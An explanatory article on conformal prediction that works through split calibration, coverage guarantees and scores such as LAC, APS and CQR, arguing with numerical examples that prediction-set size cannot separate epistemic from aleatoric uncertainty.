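# Does the Size of a Conformal Prediction Set Distinguish Epistemic from Aleatoric Uncertainty?

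## Conformal prediction sets and the two kinds of uncertainty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of candidate answers. A conformal image classifier might return {fox squirrel, grey fox} instead of a single label, and a conformal model of house prices returns an interval. The user picks an error level α in advance, for example 0.1, and the method builds sets that contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. Much of its appeal is that it works with any model, including an inaccurate one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the idea in the late 1990s.

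Conformal prediction sets can differ in size from input to input, and many users treat the size as a measure of uncertainty. But a prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model rests on too little knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Whether users can distinguish the two from set size depends on how the sets are constructed.

### The split conformal algorithm

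The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. It needs two separate sets of labelled examples, a training set used to fit the model and a calibration set of n examples held out from fitting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure in four steps.

1. Fit the model on the training set and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x according to the model. Higher means worse.
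2. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true answer.
3. Sort these n scores in increasing order and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input x, keep every candidate y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

The first three steps happen once. After that, the calibration examples influence later predictions only through the single number q. (Full conformal prediction, the older and costlier version, refits the model for each candidate label of each new input.)

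If the calibration set is too small, no finite threshold exists and the prediction set has to include every possible answer. With α = 0.1, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration examples, because the rank in the third step then exceeds n. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses about 500 calibration examples in its opening illustration.

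### What the coverage guarantee promises

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new example are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a finite pool. An input from a different source than the calibration data generally violates it, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

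Suppose that exchangeability holds and that no two scores tie. The score of the new example with its true answer is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among all the scores. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1), and the choice k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ makes that probability at least 1 − α. Since the true answer enters the set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold,

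P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set for the input X and Y is the true answer. Without ties the probability also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so coverage lands close to its target.

This argument does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid sets. Each set is then a useless random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the true one at the guaranteed rate.

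Statisticians call this property marginal coverage because the probability is averaged over inputs, so it does not guarantee coverage at any particular input. Suppose the sets always contain the true answer for the easy four fifths of inputs, but only half the time for the hard fifth. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which meets a 90% target despite the poor coverage on hard inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who cares how reliable a test result is for her, not for patients on average.

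The patient wants conditional coverage, a probability of at least 1 − α that the set contains the true label at each input x. No method can achieve this without strong assumptions about the data, so Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, try to approximate it. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, use an earlier theorem to show that, when inputs vary continuously, a classifier that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return every label.

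Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets, but anyone who applies the method has only one. For independent data and scores without ties, the coverage for a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k (Dewolf, 2024, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*). At α = 0.1, this distribution has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration examples and about 1.3 points with 500.

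### Residuals, probabilities and cumulative probabilities

Coverage holds for any score, but the score determines how large the sets are and how their size varies between inputs. For numerical answers, the simplest score is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. Its width, 2q, is the same for every input, however noisy or unfamiliar.

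In an example from Dewolf, a model predicts the weights of objects and the threshold is 4, so every interval extends 4 units to either side of the prediction. If the errors in one subgroup of objects followed a Poisson distribution with mean 3, the intervals would cover only about 82% of that subgroup, and a reader couldn't tell this from their width. A common repair is to divide the residual by σ(x), an estimate of the spread of the outcome at x. The width then becomes 2qσ(x), where q is the threshold for the scaled residuals, so it varies with x. All of this variation comes from σ(x), which the model learned during training, because calibration only multiplies σ(x) by a constant.

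For classification, the most direct score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label, s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x). The method that uses this score is called LAC, for least ambiguous set-valued classifier. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rank in the third step is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, LAC keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An input with predicted probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) then gets a set of one label, (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) gives two labels, and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) gives all three.

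Sadinle and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are the true ones, this kind of rule has the smallest average set size of any rule with the same marginal coverage. The theorem covers only the average over inputs, so the size of any one set may not be a sensible measure of uncertainty for that input, and it can be a very poor one. For example, in a problem with four labels and the same threshold, probabilities of (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) all fall short of 0.30, so a nearly flat prediction produces an empty set, the smallest possible. Sadinle and colleagues propose either filling empty sets with the label that an ordinary classifier would choose or relaxing the thresholds until no empty sets remain.

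Romano and colleagues also object that LAC applies the same probability cut-off to easy and hard inputs, which can leave hard inputs with too little coverage even when the model has learned the correct probabilities. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), is based on how someone who knew the true probabilities would build a set. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target of 90%, they would add labels from the most likely downwards until the total reached 0.9, which takes two labels. A label's APS score is therefore the total probability of that label and all labels ranked above it. A variant called RAPS discourages large sets by adding a penalty that grows with the label's rank.

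The choice between these scores can change which inputs appear uncertain. Suppose that calibration with APS gives a threshold of 0.95, and the prediction set includes every label whose score is at most that threshold. The four predictions above then give the following results.

| Predicted probabilities | LAC set size (threshold 0.70) | APS set size (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 1 | 1 |
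| (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 2 |
| (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) | 0 | 3 |

In the third row, APS drops one of two equally probable labels. Implementations also differ in whether they keep the last label. Angelopoulos and Bates always include the label that takes the running total past the threshold, so that no set is empty, and their rule would give sets of two, three, three and four labels. Romano and colleagues decide at random whether to keep it. A set size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score and the rule that produced it.

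### Conformal p-values

A second way to build the same sets treats each candidate label as a hypothesis to test. The conformal p-value of a label is the share of scores, counting the label's own, that are at least as large as the label's score. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, write it as

π(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

and keep the labels with π(y) > α. A small p-value means that few calibration examples fitted their true answers as badly as this candidate fits the input, which counts against the candidate.

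The two constructions agree, as can be checked with the 19 calibration scores. P-values come in steps of 1/20, so a label's p-value exceeds 0.1 when it is at least 3/20, which requires at least two calibration scores at or above the label's own. This happens exactly when the label's score is no larger than the second-largest calibration score, which is the 18th smallest of the 19 and so the threshold q. The same holds for any n and α, because the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ leaves the minimum number of calibration scores at or above the threshold needed for a p-value above α.

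Suppose the largest of the 19 calibration scores is 0.88. For the prediction (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the third label has a LAC score of 0.85. Only one calibration score is at least that large, so the label's p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, which equals α, and the label is excluded. For (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), the second label has a score of 0.94, which is above every calibration score, so its p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Some authors, including Dewolf, keep labels whose p-values equal α. Their rule would include the label with p-value 0.10, but the two conventions differ only at exact ties. The p-values are not probabilities of the labels and need not add up to one.

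### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the process that generates outcomes, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, and a dictionary would remove it. The uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric and would remain however many earlier tosses had been recorded.

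The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects them with philosophy's old distinction between probability as the stable frequency of an event and probability as a degree of belief. It also observes that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

For a model that learns from labelled examples, epistemic uncertainty has two parts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the first approximation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how far the fitted predictor is from the best one in the chosen class of models. More training data shrinks this gap. The second part, which they call model uncertainty, concerns how far that best predictor is from the truth. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points one collects, and only a richer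 class of models helps. Most methods ignore model uncertainty and assume that the class contains the truth. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares usage among physicists and machine learning researchers, likewise notes that machine learning researchers usually use "epistemic" to mean uncertainty in the model's fitted parameters.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the information available. Suppose two diseases cause the same symptoms but differ in a blood marker. For a model that receives only symptoms, the uncertainty between the diseases is aleatoric, because more symptom records would not remove it. Adding the marker to the inputs makes the diseases distinguishable, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic, because the model still has to learn the boundary between them from data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that extra features tend to lower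 aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Dewolf goes further, saying that in a deterministic universe, a complete enough description of the inputs would leave no aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody has such a description in practice, so uncertainty can be called irreducible only relative to a fixed set of features and a fixed class of models.

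### First-order predictors, second-order predictors and credal sets

Most classifiers are first-order predictors, which give one probability distribution over answers for each input. A single distribution cannot distinguish the coin from the Swahili word, because (0.5, 0.5) describes both. Bayesian averaging does not help by itself. A statistician who averages over a range of beliefs about a coin's bias, and reports only the average chance of heads, will report one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is known.

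A second-order predictor keeps the missing information by giving a distribution over answers together with a measure of uncertainty about that distribution, for example as a distribution over distributions. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, is one practical way to do this. Suppose two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for some input. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. Each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, reflects disagreement between the models, and researchers commonly take it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If both models had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but the difference would be zero.

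There is no agreed way to reduce a second-order distribution to a single number. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the variance, an obvious candidate, is not highest for the uniform distribution, which many people would regard as the state of least information.

A credal set represents ignorance as a set of probability distributions, all treated as compatible with what is known, without assigning them weights. A person who knows a coin is fair has a credal set with one member, while a person who knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8 has a set containing every distribution in that range. One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, which is zero for the first person and about 0.28 bits for the second. Someone who starts with every conceivable prior in the set cannot learn from data, because for any finite sample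 there are some priors that the sample leaves unchanged. In practice the set has to exclude some priors from the start, and the choice of which to exclude is partly arbitrary.

A conformal set contains answers, whereas a credal set contains distributions. LAC and APS, as described above, also start from a first-order predictor.

### Why people read set size as uncertainty

In the LAC example, the set grows from one label to three as the probabilities flatten out, which is what we want from a measure of uncertainty. Set size is also a count of labels, which any user can understand, and it comes from a procedure with a proven guarantee. Chau and colleagues describe it as a common uncertainty score for conformal prediction. Such scores help to decide when a model should abstain and which inputs may come from a changed source.

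People disagree, or are vague, about which uncertainty the size of a conformal prediction set measures. Angelopoulos and Bates write that sets grow when "the model is uncertain or the image is intrinsically hard", which covers both kinds. *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Hagos and Lundström, 2025) reports a common expectation that size captures aleatoric uncertainty, and tests it. The epistemic reading has a precedent in an idealised form of learning where outcomes contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the data, and the number of answers those hypotheses still allow measures only ignorance. Conformal sets look similar, but conformal prediction allows noisy outcomes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman surveyed the field and concluded that the role of the two uncertainties in conformal prediction was not immediately clear.

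The best response to a large set depends on which kind of uncertainty made it large. If the image is ambiguous, adding similar training images will not shrink the set much, and it makes more sense to ask a person or take a second photograph. If the training data included too few images like this one, it makes sense to collect and label more of them. Hagos and Lundström remark that a team choosing which images to label next would want to skip those with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty.

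The prediction (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) could come from a well-trained model given a blurred photograph that people label in three different ways, or from a barely trained model given a sharp picture of a cat. With the same threshold, LAC returns the same three labels in both cases. How much set size can reveal about the source of uncertainty depends on whether this result is specific to LAC's score or follows from how any conformal threshold works.

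## Why the conformal threshold mixes noise with model error

For numerical answers, simple algebra separates the two uncertainties inside the absolute residual, which makes it possible to follow each of them into the threshold. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, assume that outcomes follow Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise. The fitted model f̂ misses the truth at an input x by δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x). The absolute residual is then

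|Y − f̂(X)| = |ε + δ(X)|.

The noise ε causes aleatoric uncertainty, the model error δ(x) causes epistemic uncertainty, and the score is the magnitude of ε + δ(x).

At a fixed input x, the score is at most t with probability

F_x(t) = P(|ε + δ(x)| ≤ t | X = x).

If the model is exactly right at x, then δ(x) = 0 and the scores there vary only because of noise. If outcomes contain no noise, every score at x equals |δ(x)|. But the threshold does not come from the scores at x alone. Calibration pools the scores of all inputs, and the pooled distribution is the average of the local ones, weighted by how often each input occurs:

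F(t) = ∫ F_x(t) dP(x).

With a large calibration set, the threshold q approaches the 1 − α quantile of F. Noise and model error therefore mix twice, first within each score and again when scores from different inputs are pooled to compute the quantile. Sale and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate them afterwards. A large residual at a future input could come from either source, and the threshold does not show which.

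### Three combinations of noise and error

In the simplest case, the noise distribution and the model error δ₀ are the same at every input. The local distributions F_x are then identical, so averaging them changes nothing, and the intervals contain the true outcome with probability 1 − α at each input. Sale and colleagues write that the width here correctly reflects both uncertainties at each input, but it reflects only their combined effect. With normal noise of standard deviation 5 and no model error, the 90% threshold is 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2. The threshold is also about 8.2 with normal noise of standard deviation 3 and a constant error of about 4.4. The score discards the sign of the residuals y − f̂(x), but keeping the sign would make the constant error easy to find, because the residuals would average 4.4 instead of zero.

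In the second case, the model error is still constant but the noise varies. Suppose the model is perfect, half of the inputs have noise with standard deviation 2, and the other half have noise with standard deviation 8. The 90% threshold is then about 10.3. Intervals with that half-width contain nearly every outcome for the low-noise inputs but only 80% of outcomes for the high-noise inputs. Dividing each residual by the noise's standard deviation, σ(x), fixes this. The threshold for the scaled residuals is 1.645, so the half-widths become 3.3 and 13.2, and coverage is 90% in both halves.

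Scaling by the correct σ(x) makes the score distributions exactly identical in shape across inputs only when the model's error is zero, although Sale and colleagues argue that it does so for any constant error. Scaling divides the error δ₀ as well as the noise, so δ₀/σ(x) is larger where the noise is small. Even a perfect estimate of the noise therefore does not fully protect the intervals from model error. If the model in the example were off by 2 everywhere, the threshold for the scaled residuals would be about 2.03, and coverage would be about 85% for the quiet inputs and 95% for the noisy ones.

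In the general case, both the noise and the model's error can vary. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 everywhere and the model is perfect on half of the inputs. On the other half, its error varies from input to input, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 7.7. The residuals in that half again have a standard deviation of 8, because the variances add up (4 + 60 = 64). The threshold is still 10.3 and the coverage in each half is unchanged, but half of the inputs are now badly modelled where previously they were noisy. Someone with the complete list of calibration scores could not tell which situation had produced it. For this case, Sale and colleagues point to scores that include an estimate of the model's error at each input.

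### Two worlds with the same intervals

Dewolf gives an example in which the model ignores a relevant feature. Two features, X₁ and X₂, are uniform between 0 and 1, the outcome is normal with mean X₁ + X₂ and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts X₁. Anyone who knows this set-up can separate the uncertainties. The normal noise is aleatoric, and the omitted X₂ is the model's error. The scores, however, follow a single smooth density,

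Φ(a + 1) − Φ(a − 1) for a ≥ 0,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its 90% quantile is about 1.90, compared with 1.64 for a model that uses both features. A perfect model would also have a threshold of 1.90 if the noise had a standard deviation of 1.15. Dewolf sees "no hope of decomposing" the uncertainty in such scores without further information, because many combinations of distributions lead to the same result.

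A small change to the example makes the entire score distributions equal, not just the thresholds. In one world, the outcome is f(x) plus normal noise with standard deviation 5, and the model has learned f perfectly. In the other, the outcome is exactly f(x) + 5z, where z is a second feature that is independent of x and has a standard normal distribution. The data include z, but the chosen model class cannot use it, so the model again predicts f(x). The residuals are normal with standard deviation 5 in both worlds.

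| | World with noise | World with an unused feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the model's errors | 0 | 5 |
| 90% interval | f(x) ± 8.2 | f(x) ± 8.2 |
| 90% interval after the best possible improvement to the model | f(x) ± 8.2 | a single point |

Cases between these extremes also give the same intervals, as long as the noise and the errors are both normally distributed and their variances add up to 25. For example, their standard deviations could be 3 and 4.

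The error from ignoring z counts as model uncertainty in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's sense, even though more data of the same kind would not remove it, because z is in the data and a richer class of models would use it. If nobody had recorded z, the error would be aleatoric. Dewolf, however, finds it difficult to say whether choosing the features is part of choosing the class of models. The example also works without a neglected feature. Outcomes could be a deterministic but very irregular function of x, and a model fitted to too few points could miss them by amounts that, across all inputs, follow the same normal distribution. More training data would remove this error, but until someone collects more, the intervals are still f̂(x) ± 8.2.

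The calibration data may well contain enough information to tell the two worlds apart. A plot of the signed residuals against z would show a straight line in one world and a shapeless cloud in the other. Repeated outcomes at the same input would also help, since they vary only when there is noise. Split conformal prediction discards this information because it keeps only the threshold.

### Two coins with the same prediction set

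Both situations can also occur in classification under one model and one threshold. Suppose each input identifies one of two coins, and the label is heads or tails. The training data contain 10,000 tosses of one coin, half of them heads, and no tosses of the other. A statistician starts with a uniform prior over each coin's chance of heads and updates it on the tosses. The predicted probability of heads is then 0.5 for both coins.

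| | Coin with 10,000 tosses | Coin with no tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Central 95% range for the chance of heads | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| Posterior variance of the chance of heads | 0.000025 | 0.083 |
| Mutual information | 0.00007 bits | 0.28 bits |
| LAC set (threshold 0.70) | {heads, tails} | {heads, tails} |

Two common measures of epistemic uncertainty are the posterior variance and the mutual information, which is the entropy difference from the earlier example of the two disagreeing models. By either measure, the model is more than 3,000 times as uncertain about the second coin's chance of heads as about the first's. Yet the two coins get identical LAC sets, as they would with any other score that uses only the predicted probabilities.

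### The argument in four premises

The examples rest on a general argument, which has four premises.

1. The prediction set at an input depends only on the scores of the candidate answers there and on one threshold.
2. Those scores depend on the output of one fitted predictor.
3. The predictor is first-order (or, in regression, sometimes gives just one number).
4. Different states of knowledge can lead to the same first-order prediction.

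Two inputs with the same prediction therefore get the same set, apart from the random step in some versions of APS. This is true even if the model had ample training data for one input and none for the other. In that case, no formula that converts set size into an amount of epistemic uncertainty can be right for both.

Split conformal prediction, by construction, determines its prediction sets using only the scores and one threshold. Some variants relax this. Mondrian conformal prediction, which Dewolf also studies, computes a separate threshold for each group of inputs. This improves coverage within groups, but each group's threshold still mixes noise with model error. In the example with residuals of standard deviation 2 and 8, the two groups would get thresholds of 3.3 and 13.2, and the second threshold would be the same whether that group was noisy or badly modelled.

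LAC, APS and the absolute residual are each computed from one fitted predictor. Training several models does not by itself change this. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, compares LAC, APS and two related scores, all computed from an ensemble's average prediction. Averaging removes the models' disagreement, so the two disagreeing models from earlier would get the same set as two models that both predict (0.5, 0.5).

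Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a first-order predictor, which outputs a single distribution, can represent noise but not how far that distribution is from the true one. This is a limitation of the usual classifiers, not of conformal prediction itself.

The scores come from first-order probabilities, which cannot capture epistemic uncertainty, so set size fails to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same premise, that set sizes should capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty. This does not follow, because a model's ignorance can affect a prediction that cannot express it. Ignorance alone explained the barely trained model's large set for a sharp picture of a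 cat, and in the world with an unused feature, the entire width of the intervals came from model error.

As in the coin example, a classifier can make the same prediction from different states of knowledge. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a fitted classifier in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* They placed a test input at the centre of a plane, between clusters of points from different classes, and moved the clusters towards it. As the clusters approached, the test input gained neighbours, which reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the classes overlapped more, which increased aleatoric uncertainty. The classifier gave all classes equal probability at the test input throughout, so the entropy of its prediction stayed the same, as would any score computed from that prediction. Recalibrating at each step could have changed the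 threshold, but that would also have changed the sets at all other inputs.

This last premise is only that different states of knowledge *can* produce the same prediction. How often they do is an empirical matter. A particular kind of network might tend to give flatter predictions where it had little training data, and its set sizes would then correlate with epistemic uncertainty on that kind of data. Such correlations are consistent with the argument, but one cannot infer the cause of a large set from its size alone without knowing more about how the model behaves.

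### Intervals whose width varies by input

Some conformal methods for regression, such as the scaled residual, do much better than a constant width, but the argument still applies to them. Sale and colleagues analyse the ideal case, in which the scale equals the true noise level σ(x). In practice, one has to estimate the scale from the model's own residuals, as *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) does.

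*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit the model f̂ on the training set, compute its absolute residuals there, and fit a second model to predict their size from x. But the absolute residual is |ε + δ(x)|, so the second model estimates the typical size of noise and error together. If the noise averages zero, the expected squared residual at x is σ(x)² + δ(x)². An input with noise of standard deviation 4 and an error of 3 has the same expected squared residual as one with noise of standard deviation 3 and an error of 4. A scale fitted to squared residuals would be 5 for both inputs, so their intervals would be equally wide.

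A second problem is that a flexible model, such as a neural network, may fit its training data almost perfectly, leaving training residuals close to zero even where the model does badly on new inputs. The fitted scale then misses much of both the noise and the model error. Romano, Patterson and Candès point out that the threshold has to grow to compensate, which makes the widths less adaptive than they could be. In their experiments they also add a constant to the fitted scale, because this improves performance considerably. With the constant added, the ratio of two widths no longer equals the ratio of the two estimated spreads, let alone the ratio of two noise levels.

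Merging the two sources is reasonable if the purpose is coverage, because an interval has to be wide enough for both the noise and the model's error. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, remark that the best scale for residuals may well include both. Merging is a problem only for someone who wants to know what made an interval wide.

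Conformalised quantile regression (CQR), the method that Romano, Patterson and Candès propose, avoids residuals from a single prediction. It fits two functions on the training set, an estimate of the 5% quantile of the outcome at each x and an estimate of the 95% quantile. The score measures how far an outcome lies outside the interval between them:

s(x, y) = max{q̂₅(x) − y, y − q̂₉₅(x)}.

Suppose the estimated quantiles at some input are 10 and 20. An outcome of 23 has a score of 3, and an outcome of 14, which lies inside the interval, has a score of −4. Calibration finds the threshold t as usual, and the final interval runs from q̂₅(x) − t to q̂₉₅(x) + t. With t = 2, it would run from 8 to 22. If the estimated quantiles were too far apart, t would be negative and the intervals would shrink.

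The width of a CQR interval is the gap between the estimated quantiles plus 2t. The gap varies by input and estimates the spread of the outcome, while the 2t term corrects for errors in the estimated quantiles by the same amount at every input. As with plain residuals, the result does not cleanly separate noise from model error, because a poor fit can also make the gap too wide or too narrow, and t reflects only how the estimates perform on average over inputs.

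Rossellini and colleagues criticise CQR for this. They give the example of a medical study in which a poorly represented demographic group has a narrower range of outcomes than a well-represented one. The poorly represented group has high epistemic uncertainty and low aleatoric uncertainty. CQR will tend to give it narrow intervals, even though the model was trained on less data from these patients.

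They reproduced the problem in a simulation with a single feature between 0 and 1. Near 0 there are few training points, the average outcome oscillates rapidly and the noise is small. Near 1 there are many points and the noise is larger. They used a sample size of 100 and neural networks that overfitted substantially, and repeated the experiment 150 times. CQR reached its 90% target on average, but its intervals contained the outcome far too rarely near 0 and too often at higher values. A variant that makes the correction proportional to the gap between the quantiles did not fix this, because it added the most width near 1, where it was least needed. In this simulation, reading width as epistemic uncertainty would have led to misplaced confidence near 0. Their own remedy bases the correction on how much several fitted quantile estimates differ at each input.

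Width also depends on the method, even when the data and coverage are fixed. Romano, Patterson and Candès compared the methods on 11 datasets, using neural networks of nearly the same design. The intervals had an average width of 2.16 with plain residuals, 1.81 with scaled residuals and 1.40 with CQR, and all three methods covered about 90% of outcomes. The noise in the data was the same each time, so a width of 2.16 cannot be read as a property of the data.

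### Why average set size falls with more training data

Set size usually falls as a model learns because it depends on the model's errors as well as on noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the model's errors across inputs have a standard deviation of 4. The half-width is then 8.2. If more training data reduce the standard deviation of the errors to 1, the half-width falls to 5.2, and it approaches 4.9 as the errors vanish. The difference between 8.2 and 4.9 is due entirely to epistemic uncertainty.

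Seeing that difference requires comparing two models, however. Someone who has only the first model, with its half-width of 8.2, does not know whether better training would reduce that half-width to 4.9, to zero or not at all. A learning curve, which plots average set size against the amount of training data, can show that part of the average was reducible, but not how much of the set at a particular input was reducible.

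The prediction set at an input can shrink even if the model has learned nothing about that input. In the example where noise has a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the model makes large errors on half of the inputs. If new data remove those errors, the threshold falls from 10.3 to 3.3 for all inputs. Intervals in the other half, which the model already predicted perfectly, also shrink by about two thirds because the errors in the first half had widened them.

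Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give comparisons of average set size a firmer basis. They ask how much the average falls when a model receives an additional feature. They assign each set a loss of one unit per label, plus 1/λ units if the set omits the true label, where λ is between 0 and 1. The set with the lowest expected loss contains every label whose true probability is at least λ, which is the LAC rule with a probability cut-off of λ. A feature's value is the amount by which it lowers this minimum expected loss.

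Suppose the two diseases from earlier, which only a blood marker can tell apart, are equally likely. If λ is 0.3, the best set without the marker contains both diseases and has a loss of 2. With the marker, the best set contains one disease and has a loss of 1, so the marker reduces the loss by one label. Zhang and Bates prove that the average of this reduction over all λ equals the ordinary mutual information between the feature and the label, which here is 0.69 nats, or one bit.

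They also prove that the actual fall in the average size of LAC sets lies between two such values, up to terms that depend on calibration and on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This supports using average set size to compare features, but not to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty, because model error enters the result by loosening the bounds. Zhang and Bates warn that, in practice, the looser bounds could allow a degraded version of a feature to look more informative than the original.

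Adding the feature z would also distinguish the two worlds from earlier. The intervals would shrink to a point in the world where z determines the outcome and stay at ± 8.2 in the world where the variation is noise. But this requires a second model and a good guess about which feature the first one lacks.

### Which premises a method can drop

The argument applies to any method that uses split calibration and a single first-order predictor, whichever score it uses. Researchers have tried to drop the two premises about the predictor. Rossellini and colleagues use several fitted models instead of one and let disagreement among the models affect the score. Full conformal prediction refits the model, and Zargarbashi and colleagues relate the resulting change in set size to posterior variance. Javanmardi and colleagues replace the first-order predictor with one that outputs credal sets.

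With any of these changes, ignorance at an input can enlarge the set at that input. But noise can enlarge it too, and size is a single number, so it can't show which one did. The radio galaxy paper adds that, with K possible labels, size can express at most K levels of uncertainty. For the two coins and a 90% target at each input, even a method that accounted for the full range of plausible probabilities would have to return {heads, tails} for both. Neither label has a 90% chance for the coin with 10,000 tosses, and neither is certain to have at least a 90% chance for the coin with no tosses.

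## Whether set size measures aleatoric uncertainty

Even if set size cannot separate the two uncertainties, it might still track one of them. The usual candidate is aleatoric uncertainty, because the scores come from first-order probabilities. This argument would be reasonable if those probabilities were exactly right, because there would be no epistemic uncertainty left and differences in set size between inputs would depend only on the true label distributions and the choice of score.

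Many researchers measure aleatoric uncertainty by softmax entropy, the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities. In a practical version of the argument, Hagos and Lundström expect set size to rise with this entropy if the classifier is nearly perfectly calibrated. But epistemic uncertainty can also flatten the predicted probabilities, so a close match between set size and softmax entropy would not by itself show that either one measures aleatoric uncertainty.

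### A bound on the average noise

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, give the claim some theoretical support. They measure noise by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the entropy of the true label distribution at each input, averaged over inputs. It is zero if every input determines its label, and 1 bit if every label is a fair coin toss between two options. For K labels, n calibration examples and an error level α below 0.5, they prove that

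H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C(X)|) | Y ∉ C(X)] + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · E[log |C(X)| | Y ∈ C(X)],

where |C(X)| is the set size and h(α) is the entropy of an event with probability α.

The proof adapts Fano's inequality from information theory. Suppose we learn an input's label in two stages. We first learn whether the prediction set contains the label, which gives us at most h(α) bits on average. We then learn the label itself, which gives us at most log |C(X)| bits if it is in the set and log(K − |C(X)|) bits if it is not. Together, the two stages must give us at least as many bits as the label's entropy.

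With ten labels, α = 0.05 and one label in every set, the bound is about 0.44 bits. With two labels in every set and a large calibration set, it is about 1.39 bits. Small sets therefore guarantee little noise on average. But the inequality gives only an upper bound on conditional entropy, so large sets guarantee almost nothing about the noise. For example, a poor classifier might return nine of the ten labels for every image, which gives a bound of 3.3 bits even if the images determine their labels and the true conditional entropy is zero.

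The same kind of inequality gives a lower bound on average set size. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Tilted Mondrian* to explain why no method can reach its coverage target with small sets if labels are hard to predict from the inputs. Model error can raise the average far above this bound. Correia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with six training objectives. At a 99% coverage target, the average size of the LAC sets ranged from 14.6 to 66.5 labels, although the noise in the photographs was the same each time.

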